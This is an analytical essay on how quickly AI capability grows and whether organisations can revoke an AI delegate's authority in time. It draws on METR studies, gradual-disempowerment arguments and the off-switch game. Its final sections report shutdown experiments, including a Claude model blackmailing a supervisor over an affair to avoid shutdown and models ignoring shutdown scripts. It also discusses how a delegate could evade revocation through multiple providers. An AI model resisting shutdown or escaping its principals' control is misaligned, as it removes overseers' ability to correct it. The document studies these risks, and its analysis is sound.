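The law can be applied to the company's revocation window, which was 12 months when the gap doubled every four. Suppose those four months reflect research at human speed, and AI then speeds up part of the research:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs ten times faster | Window in months | Window if that share takes no time |
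|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 8.4 | 8 months |
| Half | 1.8 | 6.6 | 6 months |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 5 weeks |
| 99% | 9.2 | 1.3 | 4 days |

The company needs six months to respond, so only the first two rows leave it enough time. A bottleneck that covers 10% of the work rules out runaway growth, but the window for revoking the grant still closes long before the company can act. More than half of the work has to stay slow to guarantee the company more than enough time, however fast AI becomes.

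Narayanan's account of software engineering is close to the first row. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and he says the other two parts have, if anything, expanded to fill the time saved. Mounk asks why this should last, since new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start.

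Research at AI companies may fall between the first and third rows. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May its Claude models had written 80% of its merged code, but that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Computing power can be a tighter limit than the formula implies. If the cluster is busy around the clock, researchers who finish their code sooner wait longer for a machine, and the number of experiments per month doesn't rise. Running more experiments takes more chips. The factories that make them take years to build, and installing the chips requires buildings with enough electricity. An AI that designed a better chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for the chip to be manufactured and installed.

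Narayanan and Kapoor call such limits external. They argue that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design, and that recursive self-improvement therefore won't lead to superintelligence. The futurist Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models working alone completed only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Those records end in July 2026, and Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

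But researchers can shrink the slow share, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. If AI chose experiments so well that each project needed only half a day of training runs, the maximum speed-up in the example would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. AI could also test more ideas on small models or find training methods that need fewer chips. Chip supply would then limit growth less than it seems to, at least for a while.

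Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy protects the company even less. Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) describes how factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam with electricity, and took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around it. He expects most organisations to adapt to AI about as slowly, which would mean fewer and narrower grants in the meantime. But the research company has already made its grant, and its delegate can improve with the vendor's next model whether or not law firms and hospitals have adapted.

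### What a delegate needs from other people

A delegate that had become more capable than its principals would still need things that other people control. It would run on machines in a data centre whose owner could cut the power. The contracts for those machines would be in the company's name, because the delegate would have no legal standing to sign its own. The bank could freeze the account holding its budget, and other AI systems, including competitors' products, could watch for signs of trouble.

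In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), the commentator Prakash Narayanan (a different Narayanan) argues that rivals, and a market in which someone has to pay for every data centre, will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year but still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at zero. His argument supports far less confidence than that, because an AI's dependence on others protects a principal only under certain conditions.

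The most important condition is that the delegate can't replace what it loses. Suppose it depends on five outside parties, and each has a 90% chance of cutting it off in time when the company asks, independently of the rest. If the delegate needs all five, any one of them can stop it, and revocation is almost certain to work. If they are five interchangeable cloud providers, all five have to act, and the chance that revocation works falls to 59%. A delegate that spreads its work across suppliers to get better prices would make itself harder to revoke without intending to.

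The outside parties also have to know that the grant is over and be willing to act. In October, the cloud provider ran the delegate's training job because nobody had told it not to. A provider that earned a lot from the delegate might ask for proof of wrongdoing before cutting it off.

Legal ownership doesn't solve this if the owner can't judge what is happening. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares people training AIs smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child owns the company but can't tell from interviews or references which of the adults applying to run it are loyal.

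### Erdil's forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower growth than Kokotajlo does. In a debate between them that Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In that scenario, AIs find ever more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, and the resulting feedback loop might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

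That date is a poor guide to when any particular window will close, because a delegate could surpass the company's engineers in the few skills that matter for revocation many years before AI could do every job. The 10–20% is more useful to a principal. On Erdil's numbers, a company that relied on having years would probably be right, but it would run a risk of up to one in five that growth would be faster than it had planned for. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected, including that society needs a plan for either case.

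Erdil's own forecast has also moved closer. In an earlier interview with Patel, in April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. His newer date for "full automation" is about 15 years sooner, though the two terms may not mean quite the same thing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that he now expects AIs as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

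A slow start is weak evidence about what comes later. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's research, Narayanan wrote that human bottlenecks are good because they keep people in control, as long as people still have enough chances to check the process. He thinks this could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, which he thinks regulators should target. On that point he is close to those who want to slow AI development.

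### How a window closes while capability stands still

The most serious objection to this view applies even if AI improves slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in capability or any AI that seeks power. Institutions would come to rely on AI, one sensible decision at a time, until people had little influence over those institutions.

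It begins with the competitive pressure to cut back human oversight, which Amdahl's law helps explain. Suppose the one slow day in the ten-day project is a human review instead of a training run. At first, skipping the review would save 10% of the time. Once AI has cut the other nine days to 0.9, skipping it would save 53% of the remaining 1.9 days. The human bottleneck that Narayanan values becomes the most tempting step to remove, and the temptation grows as the other steps get faster.

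Skills then fade, as they did among the company's engineers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can start before AI takes over a task, because neither firms nor workers want to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace. The shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI.

Next, the alternatives disappear. The company cancels its licence for the old scheduling software, redesigns its projects around the delegate's way of working and drops its other suppliers. People can also become attached to a particular system. When users protested at losing the "personality" of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, Narayanan called it "a whole new switching cost", according to an article published by O'Reilly. He and Akash Kapur have also written an essay, listed in *At a glance*, about how AI companies' products could lock in business customers.

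Revocation eventually becomes too expensive to justify, even though it is still possible. Suppose a delegate that goes wrong would cost the company $20 million, and taking the cluster back in January would cost $100,000 in lost work. The company should then take it back if it sees more than a 0.5% chance of that loss. Two years later, when nobody left at the company can run the cluster, taking it back might leave the machines idle for months and cost $4 million, so the company should act only if it sees more than a 20% chance. The delegate is no more capable than before, and an engineer could still switch it off, but the company needs far stronger evidence to justify doing so and has fewer people who can find that evidence.

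Freezing the delegate's abilities would do nothing about any of these costs.

The same process could affect whole countries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army. They cite states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' cooperation. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might have little reason to listen to citizens who wanted to take authority back from AI, although those citizens would have the most to gain from it.

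Trying to fix one part of this can weaken another. If AI replaced most paid work and the state supported everyone from AI profits, citizens would keep their incomes but depend on a state that no longer needed them.

This argument rests on incentives and history, and nobody has yet seen the whole sequence happen with AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The full disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe does require AI that keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. But for the company to lose its cluster, the delegate only has to be good enough that the company stops maintaining any other way to do the work.

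*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how long institutions might take to lose the ability to make their own decisions. In the simulation, the institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These dates depend on the model's assumptions, not on measurements of real institutions. Even in this pessimistic simulation, people have many years to act, and the difficulty is their failure to use them.

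### Whether institutions will act in time

Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics all describe authority as something that people hand over to AI, which means people can also limit it. Neither side's argument depends on an AI seizing power. Both sides worry more about how organisations use AI than about any threshold of intelligence. They disagree about whether institutions will set limits before their reliance on AI makes those limits unenforceable.

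Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason for optimism. Risks arise when organisations deploy AI, and there are many steps between a new model and a hospital or bank that depends on it. Somebody can intervene at each step. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. If it does, people will keep practising some of the skills that revocation requires. But supervising an AI is different from doing its work, and an organisation that switched the AI off would need people who could do that work.

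The pessimists can point to how slowly institutions respond. Narayanan tells Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with social media and will have to respond faster to AI. The guide mentions that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. An organisation that takes decades to adopt a technology may be just as slow to withdraw it. It may also fail to notice that it should, because AI is spreading through everyday decisions in ways that RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* (2026) calls "largely invisible and poorly governed".

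Narayanan and Kapoor favour a comparison with electricity, which supports both sides. Factory owners had 40 years to change their minds about electric power, but once they had rebuilt their factories around it, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding them again. If AI follows that pattern, most organisations will have years in which they can easily revoke a delegate's authority. Those years will end when they finish reorganising around the delegate, regardless of how capable it is by then.

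## Evidence on how fast capability grows after AI systems are put to work

The four-month doubling time in the research cluster example is invented, and so are the dates calculated from it. Researchers have measured capability growth, but mostly by comparing one AI model with the next. Their figures show how far a successor might exceed the delegate that the company approved in January. There is much less evidence on how a single system's capability grows while it works, takes notes, writes its own tools and collects machines and permissions.

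### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

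Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a more recent doubling time of about four months. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. These figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, though Anthropic had seen no slowdown by June 2026.

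The measure depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes, but Anthropic's later account gives an hour and a half for the same model, after METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. At the newer rate of growth, that difference equals more than three months of progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that only seven of the original 170 tasks were complex research problems taking people at least eight hours, while 66 were single steps taking 30 seconds or less. Long tasks now matter most, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

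Passing an automated test is also easier than doing a job well. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in one widely used benchmark.

The time horizon is still one of the more relevant measures for a principal. A delegate that can work for 12 hours might be able to rent machines, move work onto them and set up new accounts without help, which one that fails after four minutes can't do. However, the tests don't include anyone trying to stop the model.

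Other measures of capability have sped up too, though not all of them. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate comparison of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers may not have focused their training on that kind of work. If so, capability grows fastest in the skills that developers train hardest, and a principal can't assume that the skills relevant to revocation grow at the average rate. Skill at finding security flaws is probably among those growing fastest.

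### METR's study of Anthropic

A developer's public models lag behind its internal progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's progress using its internal data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

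The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later growth look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

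Suppose the cluster company's four-month doubling time described the period before October 2025, and the capability gap then sped up as much as the index did. With a threshold of eight times the starting gap and a six-month response, the revocation window would change as follows:

| Growth relative to the earlier rate | Doubling time in months | Window in months | Latest month to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
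| Unchanged | 4.0 | 12.0 | 6 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic) | 2.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.8 times (top of the interval) | 1.4 | 4.3 | None |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the company would have about ten days after making the grant to begin taking the cluster back. METR's estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether the company could take it back at all.

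The table assumes that a faster-rising index means a faster-growing gap, which may be wrong. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. If an index rises 10 points one year and 19 the next, but points near the top are about half as hard to gain, progress hasn't sped up. METR itself warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caveat that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have accelerated.

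METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If the faster rate had a one-off cause, it would be a poor guide to next year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible reasons why Anthropic's Mythos model scored unusually well earlier in 2026. The score might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have made a single large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. AI might also have begun to speed up the company's research, in which case the acceleration would be more likely to last.

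METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI also accounted for 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would still have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. People were still directing the work, and staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

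The 80% is hard to check because reports of individual productivity are unreliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the company's. Earlier in the year, after a poll with a median answer of about four times, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had asked Anthropic to say how much thought went into such polls. Even if everyone answered accurately, the company would gain much less than individual staff as long as other steps stayed slow (Amdahl's law).

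In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group studied, perhaps because they knew from earlier research that people overestimate such gains. Controlled experiments can underestimate the gains. METR (2026) found that its trial of software developers was missing tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, so the measured benefit was probably too low.

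Measuring code output avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold increase would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. Taken together, this evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a 1.5-fold speedup from a 2.5-fold one.

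### What outsiders can't see

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against relying on the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, at least for a grant whose window is shorter than a year. The finding is weak, though, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

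Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions, outsiders can examine the benchmark trend much more easily than the reasons for thinking it will continue. Members of METR's team also disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen.

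The study did show how public information can mislead a principal. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's estimate from public data for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and METR's rose to 1.9 partly because it included unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

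A principal that buys its delegate from such a vendor would see none of this growth until the vendor released a new model, and would then see several months of it at once.

Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

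### A faster fall in pretraining loss

The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have happened at OpenAI too. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures for how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

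A fall in pretraining loss is useful evidence because pretraining happens before developers train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks, so better preparation for tests can't easily explain the fall. But dividing a four-month doubling time by seven, to get 17 days, would be a mistake. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed that two models can have nearly the same loss and very different abilities, and nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's skill at avoiding revocation. The figure supports the claim that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show how much faster the abilities that matter here are improving.

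### Doing research and choosing what to research

Some of Anthropic's tests isolate the skills that an AI would need to build its own successor. In one, the company gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

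That is a doubling every 2.7 months if treated as a growth rate. Anthropic warns against anchoring on the size of the speed-up, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and real training code has usually had much of its inefficiency removed already. Comparing models on the same task is more reliable, and it shows rapid improvement at a job where the goal is fixed and success is measured by speed.

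Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in records of real work with Claude when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI or the person had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

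The researchers had picked moments when people chose badly, so these percentages don't show that AI has better judgement than people. In 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models chose better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would make the better choice about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, although it covers only five months and a Claude model judged the choices.

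In a longer experiment, Claude agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model at its best. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 combined hours of work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A delegate with access to a research cluster could therefore already do much of the work of improving AI, but mainly on problems defined by someone else.

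### Growth within one deployed system

None of these measurements follows one delegate through nine months of service. The closest evidence comes from short experiments in which the underlying model stays fixed while the system around it changes.

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes on problems they had already attempted. GPT-4o's success rate at Game of 24, a number puzzle, rose from about 10% to 99% because it found a short program that solved the puzzles, saved it in its notes and reused it. That one note produced most of the improvement, and at 99% there was little left to gain. Learning of this kind may come in jumps, which a steady doubling time would describe badly.

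Tools that an agent writes for itself can produce larger changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own software, tested the results and built on the successful versions. Its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying model. The improvements included better tools for editing files and handling long documents. Commercial agents already come with good versions of such tools, so a delegate bought today might gain less. If its new tools widened the gap 2.5-fold, matching the rise in this agent's score, the company's window would shorten by about five months.

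These experiments measured problem-solving over days or weeks, on benchmarks with clear scores. An AI delegate managing a cluster would learn different things, and might lose skills as its notes accumulated. The evidence supports planning for sudden gains within a deployment, but does not provide a reliable estimate of their rate.

Measurements of agents acquiring money are even more limited. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and it lost money. The shop did better in a second phase, but by then Anthropic had switched to newer models and added tools, so the results don't separate growth between models from growth while a model was in service. Results from one shop also can't establish how quickly a delegate with a large budget could accumulate resources.

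The number of copies is easier to estimate because it depends on prices and computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 25-fold annual growth across the whole industry, which implies that the number of AI systems running at a given level of ability doubles every 2.6 months. A single delegate's copies will grow only as fast as its principal's budget and permissions allow. Access grows too unevenly to have a doubling time, since a single password or unlisted route can open many systems at once.

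### Whether progress will speed itself up

Forecasts of growth often depend on a parameter called r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. If r is 2, capability doubles twice when total effort doubles. The total includes all past and new effort, so each doubling usually requires more work than the last.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as capable, research also goes twice as fast. With an r of 2, each doubling of the software takes about 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but the AI does that work at twice the speed, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. More generally,

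Time for each doubling relative to the last = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, progress speeds up by itself, and below 1 it slows down unless people add more computers or researchers.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by Forethought, uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Here is what those values would mean for the company, if the gap grew in step with the software and its first doubling took four months:

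| r | Time for each doubling relative to the last | Window in months | Latest month to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 47 | 41 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal for progress over many years. But when a grant's window covers only three doublings, an r of 1.2 instead of 1.0 shortens it by little more than a month. The company would gain more from learning how long the first doubling will take. Even an r of 3.6 gives a longer window than the seven months in the earlier example of runaway growth. In that example each doubling took half as long as the last, which requires that doublings never become harder.

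Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates are informed judgements based on uncertain inputs.

The formula applies fully only once AI does nearly all the research, and forecasts of that date vary widely. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data after METR's report and got a date near the end of 2027. Research can accelerate before it is fully automated, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing. The 2026 measurements suggest that AI was already speeding up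 research while people still directed it.

### Epoch AI's test of real work

The strongest evidence against very rapid automation comes from Epoch AI's tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch graded the results by hand and found that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index.

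That difference between two models with similar index scores is a reason to distrust any single measure of capability, including the one behind METR's figure of 1.9. The models' weaknesses were in parts of research that are hard to grade automatically. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a system that had to judge whether its successor was an improvement.

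But Epoch measured capability at one date, so its result doesn't give a growth rate. A model at 65% of the standard could reach it in a few months or take years. The results also varied by task, and two Claude models already matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A delegate also doesn't need to be a good researcher to keep control of a cluster. It might write an unoriginal report and still be better than the company's engineers at finding an unlisted route to a cloud account.

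### Which doubling times a principal can use

Four months is a defensible doubling time for the length of software tasks that new models can finish. The older figure of seven months is now useful mainly as a slow-growth scenario. Neither figure measures the capability gap, but a principal with no better estimate could provisionally use four months to estimate how fast upgrades widen the gap.

It should also check its plans against a doubling time of two months. METR's baseline began in March 2024, when time horizons may already have been doubling about every four months, and a rate 1.9 times as fast would shorten that to 2.1 months. Anthropic's four-month figure probably already includes some of the acceleration, so two months is a cautious assumption rather than a best estimate.

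| What the principal wants to know | Doubling time to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When successors will do longer software jobs unaided | 4 months, or 7 as a slow case | Few long tasks, mostly with checkable results |
| How fast the gap grows through upgrades | 4 months, or 2 as a fast case | Nobody has measured the gap itself |
| How many copies a growing computing supply could run | 2.6 months | An industry-wide estimate from March 2025 |
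| How fast one delegate improves between upgrades | None, so allow for jumps | Short experiments on narrow tasks |

If the threshold is eight times the starting gap, doubling times of seven, four and two months give windows of 21, 12 and six months. A company that needs six months to respond has ample time in the first case, but in the last it would have to start on the day it made the grant. The cluster company could narrow that range by testing each new model in the same way on whether it can keep an account that an engineer is trying to close. A few such tests would help the company estimate its own deadline more than a more precise figure for benchmark growth would.

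## Evidence on when revocation fails and how quickly people respond

The revocation window depends on how fast the gap grows and how large it can get before revocation would fail. Revocation is easy if the delegate accepts it. If the delegate might not, its principals have to notice that something is wrong and stop it while they still can. Evidence on whether a delegate would accept revocation comes mainly from theory and small experiments. There is now more concrete evidence on how quickly people notice and stop a problem, because several organisations have published dated accounts of AI agents that attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026.

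### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot has a plan worth U to a human, where U is positive if the plan would help and negative if it would do harm. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

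Suppose the human always judges the plan correctly. Good plans then go ahead and bad ones don't, so waiting is worth U when U is positive and zero otherwise. If the robot doesn't ask, it acts when the plan looks good on average and switches itself off when it looks bad. The robot's gain from deferring is therefore

Gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over all the values the robot thinks U might have. If a plan is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5, because the human stops the bad version, so the gain is 0.5. The gain is never negative, because the human's decision gives the robot free information about what the human wants.

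But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer of its plan. The table assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The last column drops the assumption of a perfect human and supposes that people misjudge good and bad plans equally often:

| Standard deviation of U | Gain from deferring to a perfect human | Highest human error rate at which deferring still pays |
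|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

A delegate that has spent nine months learning what a company wants has less to gain from asking its managers than it did on its first day. It may also have learned how often those managers are wrong. In the bottom row, a manager who gets one decision in a hundred wrong is already too unreliable to be worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

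The game also assumes that waiting has no penalty. If the delay from each request for approval reduced the delegate's payoff by 0.05, the delegate would still ask when the standard deviation was 1 but not when it was 0.5. Making the delegate very unsure of its principal's wishes isn't a good solution either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an overly uncertain robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

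The result depends most on the assumption that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. A delegate with some other aim learns nothing useful from being switched off. The game is therefore a reason to worry even about a well-meaning delegate, because its incentive to defer could fade in the same months that its principals are losing the ability to make it defer.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed a bleaker result from different assumptions. An agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with its off switch, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that some natural replies reject that condition, and gives the example of a dog that would rather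 eat what it has found in the street but drops it when asked. If developers can train an AI whose preferences change in the same way when its principal tells it to stop, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Experiments on shutdown

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

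Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 13 models. They gave each model a list of mathematics problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

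Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if it interrupted their work left Grok 4 at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when the researchers said that this instruction took priority over all others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the team explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped when the team told them why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

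The models therefore seem to have been resolving a conflict between instructions to finish the problems and to shut down, more than trying to survive. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this is one study of one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He concludes that the study provides little evidence about whether an AI would resist when its actions could lead to catastrophe. That seems right, but a small failure rate could still cause trouble for a company that delegates to a group of agents. If each of 100 agents had an independent 2% chance of ignoring a shutdown request, the chance that at least one would ignore it is 87%.

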